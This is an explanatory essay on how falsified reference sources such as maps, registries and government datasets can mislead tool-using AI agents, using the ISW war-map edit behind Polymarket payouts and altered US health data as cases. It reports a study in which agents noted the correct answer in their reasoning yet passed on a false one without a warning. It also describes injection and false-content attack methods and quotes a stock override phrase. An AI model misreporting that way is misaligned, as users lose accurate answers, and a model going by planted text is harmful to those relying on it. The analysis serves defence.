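# Authoritative reference sources as single points of failure for tool-using AI agents

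## How AI agents come to rely on a few reference sources

A tool-using agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that calls search engines, databases or other software and acts on the results. Companies use such agents for tasks such as handling emails, invoices and disputed refunds. Much of the information an agent needs for this work is not in the model, because it changes too often or is too local, such as whether a road is open this morning, who holds an office, or how warm it was at noon. The agent gets these facts from a reference source, which is a map, registry, tracker, dataset or encyclopedia that others consult to settle what is true. People rely on the same sources, but a person usually considers the information before acting on it. An agent may act without any human review, and then anyone who can edit the source can change what the agent does without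 altering the agent itself.

### From a lookup to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains how software acts on that text. The developer gives the model a list of available operations and the format for requesting each one. Given a task, the model writes a structured request for one of them. The developer's software runs the operation, which may be a database query, a web request or a file write, and sends the output back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then either writes another request or finishes. For web searches, Anthropic's servers run this cycle, and one request from the developer can trigger several searches before the developer receives an answer.

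The model receives only text from the database or the map. This text joins the task and earlier results in the model's context, which the model uses to produce its next step. Nothing in the cycle checks whether the text is true. A developer can add a check, but that check is another lookup that depends on its own source.

In an invented example, a delivery firm uses an agent to plan its vans' routes. On Monday evening, somebody marks the East Bridge as closed on a public map, although it is open. That night, a commercial routing service makes its regular copy of the map's data, including the false entry. At eight on Tuesday morning, the firm asks the agent to get a parcel of medicines across the river by nine. The agent queries the routing service, reads that the bridge is closed, and sends the van by the next crossing, forty minutes away. At ten, a volunteer corrects the public map, but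 the routing service won't copy it again until that night, so the agent keeps sending vans the long way round for the rest of the day.

Every component worked as its maker intended, and the agent's log would show a valid call, a well-formed answer and a sensible route. The correction came too late because the agent was reading a downstream copy, a version of a source's data held by another service. Such a copy may still contain an error after the source has corrected it.

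Something similar has happened to human drivers. The City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, a press release about March 10, 2026, describes how Google Maps showed an open stretch of the A3 motorway as closed for more than half a day. Many drivers left the motorway for detours and clogged the city at rush hour. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* covers a wider episode in May 2025, when false closures appeared on motorways all over Germany during a holiday. Brussels Signal's *If Germans invaded Belgium again would they use Google Maps* (2025) lists the sources of Google Maps' traffic data as outside data providers, public authorities and user reports. Nobody in these accounts alleges sabotage, and none of them involves an AI agent. An agent reading the same data would probably have taken the same detours, though this is an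 inference. Drivers in 2025 could check Apple Maps or Waze, which an agent can't do if its developer has connected it to only one map.

### Ground truth and the single point of failure

The phrase "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where scientists use observations made on the ground to calibrate measurements taken from a distance. For an automated system, it means only the value the system treats as correct without checking it further. That value can be wrong, as it was on that Tuesday, when the agent's ground truth was "closed" although the bridge was open.

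A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. TechTarget's *single point of failure (SPOF)* gives the standard example of a data centre in which one server runs an application. If the server fails, the application stops and people notice. A falsified reference source is worse because it keeps returning answers promptly and in the right format, which makes the failure harder to notice. The usual protection against an outage is a second server, but duplication works less well here because a second copy of a falsified source contains the same false information.

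Developers have built in some of this reliance on purpose. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* that agents accept the output of their tools as ground truth. They point out that developers want models to defer to outside sources because models sometimes invent things when answering from memory, but that this deference also exposes models to false sources.

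In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a web search tool, then rewrote the search results to support a false answer. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the agents repeated it 68.0% of the time on average. On questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool, the agent still gave the false answer in 56.4% of cases. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results. In some cases from the wider study, which also covered other tools, the agent questioned a tool's output in its reasoning and even stated the right answer there, but still passed on the wrong one without a warning.

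When Yang and colleagues inserted an absurd answer, making "11" the German chancellor, the agents' adoption rate fell to 12.6%. Implausibility therefore offers some protection, but hardly any to the delivery firm. A bridge closure is plausible, and a person who falsifies a record on purpose will normally choose a value that looks ordinary.

### Why designers settle on one source

AI agents rely on a few sources partly to save time and money. According to Anthropic, every tool call adds at least one round trip, and for a light task the waiting can take longer than the work. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) recommends further rounds of retrieval and reasoning but concedes that they make an agent slower and more expensive to run. A firm that plans ten thousand routes a day will be reluctant to pay for checking three maps for every bridge.

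Agents also rely on some sources because of their reputation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows a model to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and calls for scepticism toward unreliable websites. This is sensible, and most people treat sources similarly. But a reputation is based on a source's past record, and even a source with a good record can contain a false entry.

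The most important reason is probably the wish for a clear rule. Two sources will sometimes disagree, and naming in advance the one that counts avoids the argument. It also improves security. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 90 test cases from Amazon researchers, includes a case in which an agent must settle a refund for a damaged item. The user tells the agent that the platform's order record fixes the amount. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer has planted a claim for $1,074.99 in the evidence. When two of the tested models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, openly resisted planted claims of this sort, they cited the source the user had named about 99% of the time. A named source therefore helps an agent resist false claims from elsewhere. It also makes write access to that source far more valuable to an attacker, because an agent following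 the same rule would pay the amount in a falsified order record.

### Who can change a source

Insiders are people whose role gives them write access that the public lacks. At the mapping organisation in the invented example, this could be a staff editor or a database administrator. An insider's false entry is made through a legitimate account and carries the full authority of the source, so confirming that it came from the map does not reveal that it is false. The internal checks with some chance of success are a rule that a second person must approve sensitive changes and a log that the insider cannot erase. From outside, the agent's developer can compare the entry with a source the insider cannot alter, such as a camera on the bridge or the highway authority's closure notices.

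Outsiders who want to corrupt a source have to use whatever it leaves open to them. Many sources let the public add or edit entries, and the history of an entry helps show how far to trust it. A road closure that a new account posted at midnight deserves less weight than one that thousands of users have seen over a week without removing. A short delay before new edits take effect would give other users time to catch some of the false ones, but it would also delay true ones, which is a serious drawback for road closures. Other outsiders interfere with what the source measures instead, for instance by dragging a barrier in front of the bridge's traffic camera. The edit history then shows nothing wrong, because the camera correctly recorded what was in front of it, so readings from other sensors nearby are a better guide.

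The owner of a reference source can also change it. A highway authority that keeps the official register of bridges may alter an entry, openly or quietly, for good or bad reasons, without breaking in or exceeding its rights. The altered entry passes a check on the record's origin, and it passes an internal approval rule because the approvers work for the owner. Comparison with other sources may also miss the change if those sources copy the register. Dated earlier versions kept by someone outside the authority help, because they show that a value changed and roughly when, but they don't show whether the change was justified. Official records change all the time because the things they describe change, so telling a correction from a falsification takes evidence about the bridge itself.

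An agent can also receive a false answer from a source whose records are intact, if something alters the answer in transit. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests data-analysis agents under this condition, using a program that changes what a tool returns but not the underlying data. If the program corrupts only one response, an ordinary retry can return the true value. Retrying does not help when someone has changed the record itself, because every query then returns the same false entry.

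### False statements and injected instructions

Most security tests for agents have dealt with a different attack, prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it with the example of a recruitment tool. The tool's developer instructs a language model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, data has acted as a command. This can happen because a language model has no separate channels for commands and data. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, wherever it came from.

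AI companies have responded with rules about commands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives text in tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions there as information. Anthropic has adopted the same principle. If the delivery agent applied it perfectly, it would not obey a map entry telling it to abandon its task and send the van to a stranger's address. But the principle would not stop the entry "East Bridge: closed", which contains no command, and the agent would use it as information, as its designers intended. Both companies also ask their models to weigh how trustworthy a source is, but a well-known map would be judged trustworthy.

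Filters have the same blind spot. A program that screens incoming text for injected instructions can look for an order addressed to the model or a request unrelated to the task. Even that is hard, and David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A plain false statement, which Schlichtkrull calls an "attack by content", may have nothing in its wording to detect. The entry "East Bridge: closed" reads the same whether the bridge is open or closed, so a filter that sees only the text can't tell if it is true.

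Zhang and colleagues measured the gap by keeping the harmful result the same and changing the form of the planted text. In the refund case, one version told the agent to issue $1,074.99, and another stated that the authorised total was $1,074.99. With no defence, instructions succeeded 15.0% of the time across five models, and false statements about the current state of affairs succeeded 18.6% of the time. Adding a filter that detects and removes suspected injections cut success to 2.4% for the instructions but only to 12.1% for the false statements. Rewording the attacks to evade detection left this pattern largely in place. A defence that restricts which tools the agent may use, and how, hardly helped against any version, lowering overall success from 17.0% to 15.4%. This is because a refund of the wrong amount goes through the same tool as a correct one. The delivery agent's detour would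 also pass such a check, because the agent's job is to send vans on routes.

These percentages probably understate the danger from an altered reference source. In all 90 cases, the planted text came from a party with no authority over the decision, and the agent had access to a record or procedure that contradicted it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where the authoritative source is itself wrong, which they class as misinformation rather than injection. They note that detecting misinformation of this kind ordinarily takes independent evidence.

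## The war map edit that settled a bet on Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and updates it daily. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and people who had bet on that advance collected their winnings. Zhang and colleagues did not test cases like this, in which the authoritative source is itself wrong.

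### The bet and the false advance

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where users bet on future events by buying shares in "Yes" or "No". Once the outcome is settled, a winning share pays one dollar and a losing share pays nothing. The rules of each bet name a resolution source, which determines the outcome. For bets on territory in Ukraine, Polymarket often uses the ISW map.

In autumn 2025 Russian forces were closing in on Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, and Polymarket ran a series of bets on whether they would capture it by various dates. Although the bets' titles referred to the town, under the rules only the capture of a single intersection counted, where Vatutina Street meets Puhachova Street. In the bet for 31 October, the last "No" shares sold for 99.9 cents. Another bet had a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 15 November.

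As that deadline approached, most observers thought a Russian capture very unlikely. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the possible profit on a "Yes" bet at up to 33,000%. At that return, shares would have cost about 0.3 cents each, and a $100 bet would have made roughly $33,000.

Then somebody edited the ISW map to show the intersection under Russian control. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported that the bet resolved as "Yes" and that the Russian advance then vanished from the map. According to Responsible Statecraft, the edit was gone by the following morning, after the winners had been paid. Ukraine was still fighting for the town weeks later.

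On 17 November ISW (2025) published a statement saying someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map. It apologised to its readers and said the edit was gone before normal work began on 16 November and had not affected its assessments. It did not mention Polymarket or betting, or say who had made the edit. The next day ISW removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from its website and from the list of people who make the daily maps. A source with knowledge of the incident told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the staffer. ISW did not confirm the firing or that it had held an investigation.

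The public evidence points to an insider but doesn't quite prove it. The motive is even less certain. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* presents the edit as an attempt to rig bets. The timing is very suspicious, but nobody has published a record of the editor placing a bet or taking money from someone who did.

Reports also differ on when the edit appeared. 404 Media reports that the false advance was on the map just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. Eastern Standard Time) on 15 November. ISW places the edit at least half a day later, on the night of 15 to 16 November Eastern time. By 404 Media's account, the advance appeared about eighteen hours before the bet's deadline and may have stayed up while ISW's staff worked on the map that day. ISW's account puts the edit close to the deadline, in which case it met the terms of the bet only if it appeared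 before midnight. Both accounts are consistent with the edit having disappeared by the time ISW began work on the 16th.

Responsible Statecraft reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) gives the same figure as trading volume. But the trading record of the 15 November bet shows only about $289,000, from 576 traders. The larger figure probably covers the whole series of dates. Volume also counts a share again each time it changes hands, so neither figure measures what the winners received. A smaller bet on the same intersection, with a deadline of 21 November, also ended with "Yes" shares at 99.9 cents. The same false edit may have settled that bet, since its rules were identical.

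### How Polymarket and UMA decide who wins

Polymarket leaves the decision to a system called the UMA Optimistic Oracle. A blockchain oracle is a service that reports facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain. This one is "optimistic" because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects.

Polymarket's documentation page *Resolution* explains how bets are settled. A user proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. A second sends the question to holders of UMA's digital token, who debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about another 48. The winning side recovers its bond and takes half of the loser's. An undisputed bet can settle about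 two hours after the proposal, while one that goes to a vote takes four to six days.

If Responsible Statecraft has the order of events right, the Myrnohrad bet can't have gone to a vote before it paid out, because the winners had their money by the next morning. There was at most one dispute, followed by a second proposal that was accepted.

Polymarket had tightened this process in September 2025, weeks before the edit, when it became able to restrict proposals on a given bet to a list of accounts approved for their record of accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), published a week before the edit, reports that the list had 177 addresses and that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. It is unclear whether the Myrnohrad bet used the list, but it would probably have made no difference. A proposer earns a good record by reading the resolution source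 correctly, and that night a correct reading of the map gave "Yes".

The two-hour window protects many bets against false outcomes. If a proposer misreads an election result, anyone can point to the official count and win half the bond. But in the Myrnohrad bet, a challenger who was sure that no Russian soldier had reached the intersection would have had to risk $750 and persuade other people that the named source was wrong, when the rules required everyone to consult that source. According to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), a proposal that nobody disputes becomes "accepted truth onchain".

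### What the rules counted as a capture

The rules that Polymarket published for the 15 November bet run to one paragraph, and several of its clauses affected what happened.

The first clause treats the intersection as captured if "any part" of it is shaded red on the ISW map by the deadline, so a small change to the shading was enough. Polymarket also ran a bet on whether Russia would capture all of Myrnohrad by 31 December, which would resolve to "Yes" only if the entire municipality was red, apart from slivers along its border. That bet drew about $1 million in volume and ended with "No" at 99.9 cents. An insider trying to win it by falsifying the map would have had to shade a whole town that Ukraine was still defending, and many more people would have noticed.

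Under another clause, once Russia captures the intersection, any later loss of control does not count. This is reasonable in an ordinary battle, where positions change hands and traders would otherwise argue about which day's map should decide. But it also means that if the intersection is falsely shaded red even once, correcting the map the next morning does not help the people who bet on "No".

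The rules make one exception to the map. If Russia gained actual control of the ground through a negotiated settlement, the bet would resolve as "Yes" whatever colour ISW used. So Polymarket was willing to let actual control override its resolution source in a case it had foreseen, but it wrote no matching exception for areas shaded red that Russia did not control.

If the ISW map becomes unavailable, the rules allow Polymarket to use DeepStateMap, a rival map from the Ukrainian open-source intelligence project DeepState. If both become permanently unavailable, a consensus of credible reporting may decide. These provisions guard against an outage, but on 15 November the ISW map was available and showed a clear answer, so nothing in the rules called for checking DeepStateMap or the news. According to Polymarket Guide's *Understanding Resolution Criteria*, when a bet names a specific website,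 only that website may settle it unless the rules expressly allow something else. A rule that required ISW and DeepState to agree before anyone got paid would have offered some protection against a false entry in one of them, but it would also have caused more delays and arguments.

The rules of the bet that paid out complicate this reading, because they end with "Any temporary glitches or errors in the map will not be considered." On a plain reading, that sentence covers the false advance, which was gone by morning. A trader on the losing side had a good argument that the bet should have resolved as "No".

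The clause failed because it names nobody to decide whether something is an error and no source to check the map against. ISW's admission would have settled the question, but it came on 17 November, after the payout. Until then, the false shading looked the same as any other shading on the map. When it disappeared, a reader who had only the map couldn't tell whether Russia had lost the position, in which case "Yes" would stand, or the shading had been a mistake, in which case it would not.

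Polymarket could perhaps have stepped in, since its documentation allows an "Additional context" notice when unforeseen circumstances call for a clarification, if the notice keeps to the question's basic intent. But ISHR, a human rights organisation, writes that Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, and The New Voice of Ukraine reports that the company did not respond to requests for comment.

### ISW's notes and Polymarket's new rule

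ISW said in its statement that the live map does not show battlefield changes in real time. Its staff adjust the map through the day as information comes in, and every adjustment remains open to review until they finish. Under Polymarket's rules, however, any red on the map at any moment before the deadline was final.

To fix this, ISW now puts a note on the map when its team starts editing. The note says that adjustments are under way and that readers should not treat the map as ISW's settled assessment for the day. When the team finishes, it replaces the note with one that marks the changes as final.

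This helps a reader who checks the map during the working day, but it would have helped less with the November edit. By ISW's account, that edit happened at night, when the map would presumably carry the note marking it as final. Someone adding a false advance at that hour has no reason to switch the note back, so the false entry would appear on a map labeled final. ISW did not say in its statement whether it had changed who can edit the map, or whether a second person must now approve an edit before it goes live. Those measures would address the risk from an insider more directly.

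ISW also objected to the betting itself, telling 404 Media that it "strongly disapproves" of betting on the war and does not consent to anyone using its maps to settle such bets. Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) covers a similar complaint from DeepState, which makes the backup map. DeepState accused Polyglobe, a mapping tool for Polymarket users, of improperly using its data to fuel bets on the war. Neither organisation had agreed to let its map settle bets. This matters for security because a publisher decides how carefully to guard its editing rights with its own readers in mind. ISW's readers are officials, soldiers and journalists, and a small overnight error that staff correct by morning does them little harm. But Polymarket's bets, which have reached $5 million for some battles in Ukraine, meant that people could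 profit from the same error.

Polymarket kept using the ISW map but changed its rules. Orrery's *Will Russia capture Pokrovka by May 31?*, a page tracking a 2026 bet on a village in Sumy Oblast, reproduces the newer wording. Red shading now counts only if it persists through the next full cycle of ISW's daily updates, and if ISW skips a day, it must last until the next finalised update. The rules also list the kinds of shading that qualify and exclude areas that ISW assesses Russian forces have only infiltrated. A bet on the village of Havrylivka, which Polymarket listed as ending on 28 February 2026, has the same persistence clause, so the change probably dates from that winter.

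The new clause would have stopped the Myrnohrad payout, because the false advance was gone by ISW's next update. Of all the changes after the incident, this one fits it best. But it works only if someone at ISW notices the false entry within about a day. If an insider made the edit during working hours, among dozens of ordinary adjustments, it might pass into the finalised map and stay there. The newer rules leave the backup clause unchanged, so DeepStateMap is still used only when the ISW map is unavailable.

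### The disputed railway in Kupiansk

After the Myrnohrad story came out, Polymarket users pointed to an earlier case. On 29 October 2025, shortly before another bet was due to resolve, the ISW map marked a railway in the city of Kupiansk as taken by Russia. Responsible Statecraft reports that two rival maps, DeepState's and Liveuamap's, showed no such advance at the time, and that heavy fighting around the railway was still going on weeks later. Polymarket's rules for bets on railway stations that month, apparently including Kupiansk, were as easy to satisfy as those for the intersection, because a station counted as captured if any part of its icon was red.

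There is little evidence that this was a sign of earlier manipulation, as some users believed. ISW has not disowned the Kupiansk shading as it did the Myrnohrad edit, and three teams with incomplete information about a moving front will often draw the line in different places without anyone cheating. People who have just lost money are also quick to suspect fraud. Responsible Statecraft leaves open whether the staffer influenced other maps for profit, and no public account goes further.

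A rule requiring two of the three maps to agree would have delayed the settlement of the Kupiansk bet, whether ISW had made an honest judgement, an honest mistake or neither. It would probably have delayed the settlement of the Myrnohrad bet too. Comparing maps can reveal a dispute, but someone then has to find out which map is right, and that may take weeks in the middle of a battle.

### What an AI agent would have done

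No AI agent is known to have acted on the Myrnohrad edit. As far as the public record shows, this was a failure of people and the rules they wrote. Some of the accounts involved may have been automated. A critic cited by Polymarket Guide said in August 2025 that most of the approved proposers were bots, but such a bot can be a simple script without a language model. By mid-2025 UMA also had an AI system called the Optimistic Truth Bot, one of several efforts to have language models settle bets, but nothing connects it with the Myrnohrad bet.

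The following is therefore inference. Suppose a developer had given a tool-using agent the rule in its simplest form, which was to pay the "Yes" side if any part of the intersection turned red on the ISW map before the deadline. The agent would have queried the map, found red at the right coordinates and released the money. It would have followed its instructions correctly. No prompt injection would have been involved, because the map contained no instructions.

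An agent with the full text of the rules might have done a little better. The sentence about temporary errors would have given it a reason to check whether the red was genuine, and a search for reports of a Russian advance would have turned up little or nothing. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the map was wrong, since a specialist map may well record the loss of one intersection before any newspaper does. Judging by the experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, most agents would still have trusted the map, because the false advance was plausible and the rules named the map as the authority. Probably the best realistic outcome is that the agent would have held the payment and asked a person to check, but only if its developer had allowed for that.

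ISW's new notes would help such an agent only if it received them. A person who opens the map sees the note next to the shading, but an agent whose developer fetches only the map's shapes and categories may get the red area without the warning that it is provisional.

The edit could also have affected agents that had nothing to do with betting. If an aid organisation had used an agent to plan deliveries around Myrnohrad that night, the agent would probably have treated the intersection as Russian-held and sent drivers another way, delaying them somewhat. The opposite edit, showing Russian-held ground as Ukrainian, could have sent them into the fighting, and a persistence rule in a betting contract would not have protected them.

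## US government datasets changed by the agencies that publish them

ISW disowned the edit to its war map within two days, so anyone who had relied on the map could learn that it had been wrong. No such correction follows when a government agency deliberately changes its own record, because authorized staff make the change on the genuine website and the new version is the official one. Several US federal agencies changed records this way in 2025. Some of the changes affected only one word in a column heading, while another reversed the government's position on whether vaccines cause autism.

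### What changed in the health datasets

*Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a letter to The Lancet, describes a table of veterans' health-care use in 2021. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published the table in 2022 and left it unchanged until 5 March 2025, when somebody renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same swap in the dataset's title and description. The dataset's change log, where the department should record modifications, was still empty on 1 May.

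To see how common this was, Freilich and Kesselheim started from the lists that federal agencies must keep of their own datasets, which Data.gov, the government's central data catalogue, regularly collects. They used entries from the VA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*. They selected datasets with a modification date between 20 January and 25 March 2025, according to AcademyHealth's *Situation Report*, and left out those that agencies update regularly, according to Galvin (2025) in *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown*. For each of the remaining 232, they took an older copy from the Internet Archive and used Microsoft Word's comparison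 tool to find differences in wording.

The agencies had substantially altered 114 of the 232 datasets, according to the letter cited in Collins's *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January*. In 106 of the 114, they had changed "gender" to "sex". The Journalist's Resource reports that 89 of the alterations affected how the data was classified, for instance through a new column heading, and about 25 affected descriptive text such as tags and summaries. In four datasets, "social determinants of health" became "non medical factors". Of the 114 altered datasets, 99 (87%) carried no note about the change. The agencies made 4% of the changes in late January and 72% in March.

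These figures come from a sample of datasets that the agencies had already marked as modified, so they don't mean that half of the government's more than 300,000 datasets changed. Freilich and Kesselheim warn that their sample may not be representative even of the health agencies, because many datasets have no archived copy. They also compared only words, not numbers, so their study can't show whether anyone altered a count or a measurement.

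### How a new heading can produce a wrong answer

Sex usually refers to biological characteristics and gender to a social role or identity. Most people would answer questions about the two the same way, but some would not, so a survey that asked about one has not measured the other.

Suppose a health survey asked 1,000 people for their gender, with "female" and "male" as the possible answers, and also asked whether they had ever had a cervical cancer test. Of the 500 who answered "female", 490 were born female and 10 were born male. Of the 500 who answered "male", 490 were born male and 10 were born female. The survey did not ask about sex at birth, so these last details are not in the data. The agency first published this table:

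| Gender | People | Had the test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 500 | 392 | 78.4% |
| Male | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |

Three years later, the agency changes one word:

| Sex | People | Had the test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 500 | 392 | 78.4% |
| Male | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |

The two tables contain the same numbers, but only the first is correct. Of the 500 people born female, 400 had the test (392 who answered "female" and 8 who answered "male"), so the true rate for that sex is 80%. The second table also shows eight people of male sex as having been tested for an organ they don't have. A careful analyst might mistake those eight records for typing errors and delete them, which would remove every transgender man who had the test from the data.

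The error in the overall rate is small, and in real data it would usually be smaller. Transgender people make up 2% of this invented survey, but around 0.9% of Australians over 16, according to Zwickl and Cheung's *Standardising Gender and Sex Data Collection in Clinical Care and Research* (2026). But small errors can matter when a result is close to a threshold. *Implications for cisgender female underrepresentation, small sample sizes, and misgendering* (2023) took body measurements of 187 people from a CDC survey and repeated the comparisons between women and men as if the survey had recorded 2% of the people under the wrong sex. In every age group but one, at least one comparison came out differently, usually the one for waist size. The sample was small, though, and of the age groups, only people in their fifties showed a statistically significant overall shift.

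The new heading is sometimes better. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the switch to "sex" made the description more consistent, because the agency had been using both words for the same data. The right heading depends on what the questionnaire asked, and the dataset may not include the questionnaire.

Nobody has reported an AI agent drawing a false conclusion from one of these datasets, but an agent would probably handle the change worse than an ordinary program. A script written in 2023 to read the "gender" column would stop with an error when that column disappeared, and a person would have to look into it. An agent that reads the headings would find "sex", reasonably assume it was the column it needed, and continue. This flexibility is normally useful, but here it would prevent the error, which is the only warning that the dataset has changed.

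### The missing explanation

The agencies have not confirmed or explained the changes. Freilich and Kesselheim think the agencies probably made them to comply with an order President Trump signed on his first day in office, which told agencies to remove messages that promote "gender ideology". Dawson (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Executive Order on Gender Continues to Reverberate* that the policy behind the order defines sex as an unchangeable binary classification and withdraws recognition of gender identity. The administration said it aimed to restore "biological truth" to federal agencies. By contrast, American Medical Association policy, as quoted by Good Morning America, is that a person's sex and gender "are not always aligned".

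HHS has been much more open where a court forced it to be. After judges ordered it to restore certain health pages, the department added a notice to them, which KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data* reproduces. The notice cites the court order, gives the date of the version that HHS had to restore, and adds the department's opinion: "This page does not reflect reality". Readers can therefore see that the page is disputed and which version they are reading, information that the VA's table does not provide.

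The real fault is arguably the missing notice. Governments have to revise their records, and an elected government may choose the terms it uses. For example, *A New Playbook*, an article on health data in the US states, reports that the federal government first issued categories for race and ethnicity in 1977 and revised them in 1997 and 2024. State health departments often rely on federal definitions to calculate figures such as diabetes rates by race, so each revision affected a great deal of other work. But these standards were published with dates, so a researcher can find out which one applied to a given survey.

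Freilich seems close to this position, and told The Journalist's Resource, "I just plead for transparency," when speaking of the 203 databases that the CDC took down in early 2025. Removing a database is more drastic than renaming a column but easier to notice, because a query for relabelled data still returns an answer instead of an error. A line in the VA's log saying that the department had renamed the column and left the responses unchanged would have prevented most of the harm to anyone who read it.

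Other critics doubt that better logs are enough. Collins, who writes for the HIV charity i-Base, argues that the administration is not a fit custodian of scientific archives and wants others to duplicate the National Library of Medicine. Michelle Kaufman, a gender researcher at Johns Hopkins, tells students to look for data with no connection to the US government. That advice is hard to follow because, as Freilich points out, nobody else has the government's reach or legal authority to collect such data. Independent copies are more practical. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab has released copies of more than 311,000 federal datasets that it collected in 2024 and 2025. Signed archives like this one let users check that a copy has not changed since it was signed.

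### The Gulf of Mexico in the federal names registry

The US Geological Survey (USGS) maintains the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), the official federal database of US place names. In January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. NPR reported that the order required an update to GNIS that would "remove all references to the Gulf of Mexico."

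Google committed to the name "Gulf of America" before it appeared in the GNIS registry. On 27 January, the company wrote on X that it had a "longstanding practice" of applying name changes once official government sources contained them (The Washington Times, 2025). By 10 February, GNIS had the new name and Google Maps showed it to users in the United States. Users in Mexico still saw "Gulf of Mexico", and those in other countries saw both names (Anchorage Daily News, 2025). Apple Maps had not changed by that evening (FlowingData, 2025), but USGS later named both map services among those that had adopted the name.

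Google adopted the new name before some of the government's own pages did. On the evening of 10 February, a search for "Gulf of America" in the USGS map viewer led to Alaska, and other parts of the USGS website used both names. In a draft statement among documents that NOTUS published, USGS staff called maintaining the registry "a standard activity" and wrote that the change had added little cost. This routine edit changed what millions of people saw on their phones because Google had made the registry its authority for names.

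The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) soon made the same change in its own database, which holds the official spellings of foreign place names. An agent that checked one federal registry against the other would have found a match, but this would not have been independent confirmation, because both registries contain names that the US Board on Geographic Names has approved, and both changed because of the same order.

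GNIS was still accurate after the renaming, because it exists to settle names for federal use and federal agencies now use "Gulf of America." A Mexican official can reject the name, but no evidence could prove either side right, because a name is a convention. Google can show one name in Houston and another in Veracruz without misinforming anyone, but it could not do the same with the depth of the water, which can be measured. Similarly, if somebody warms a government thermometer, the air around it still has a real temperature, and a second thermometer nearby can expose the false reading.

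The practical risk of a disputed name is that an agent's search will miss records that use the other name. If a user asked for every federal study of fish stocks in the gulf, an agent would miss decades of research by searching only for the new name, or recent work by searching only for the old one. A list of former names solves this, so an order to remove all references to the old name makes a registry less useful, even to people who like the new one.

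The relabelled health columns involve both naming and measurement. A government may choose to use the word "sex", but as a column heading it is also a factual claim about what a survey asked, which anyone with the questionnaire can check.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In November 2025 the CDC reversed the statement on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had shown no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism. The agency now calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out a role for infant vaccines. It also accuses health authorities of having ignored studies that support a link.

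CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, was behind the revision. It is less clear whether anyone at the CDC took part. AM 920 The Answer's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism* reports that Debra Houry, a former senior CDC official, had spoken to several of the agency's scientists and none knew of the change.

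The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed at the top with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Kennedy had needed the committee vote of the chair, Bill Cassidy, to become secretary, and KFF Health News reports that Cassidy had obtained a promise that the CDC would not remove such statements from its website. The heading contradicted the text below it, so a program that extracted only headings would have returned the old position.

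HHS justifies the revision by arguing that the old statement broke the Data Quality Act, which requires agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. In support, the page cites four official reviews from 1991 to 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. An HHS spokesman said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

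Medical organisations rejected this at once. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link between vaccines and autism (Michigan Public, *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism*, 2025). The revised page cited no new research. HHS promised that its own investigation into the causes of autism would supply the missing research, but Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) that the investigation had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

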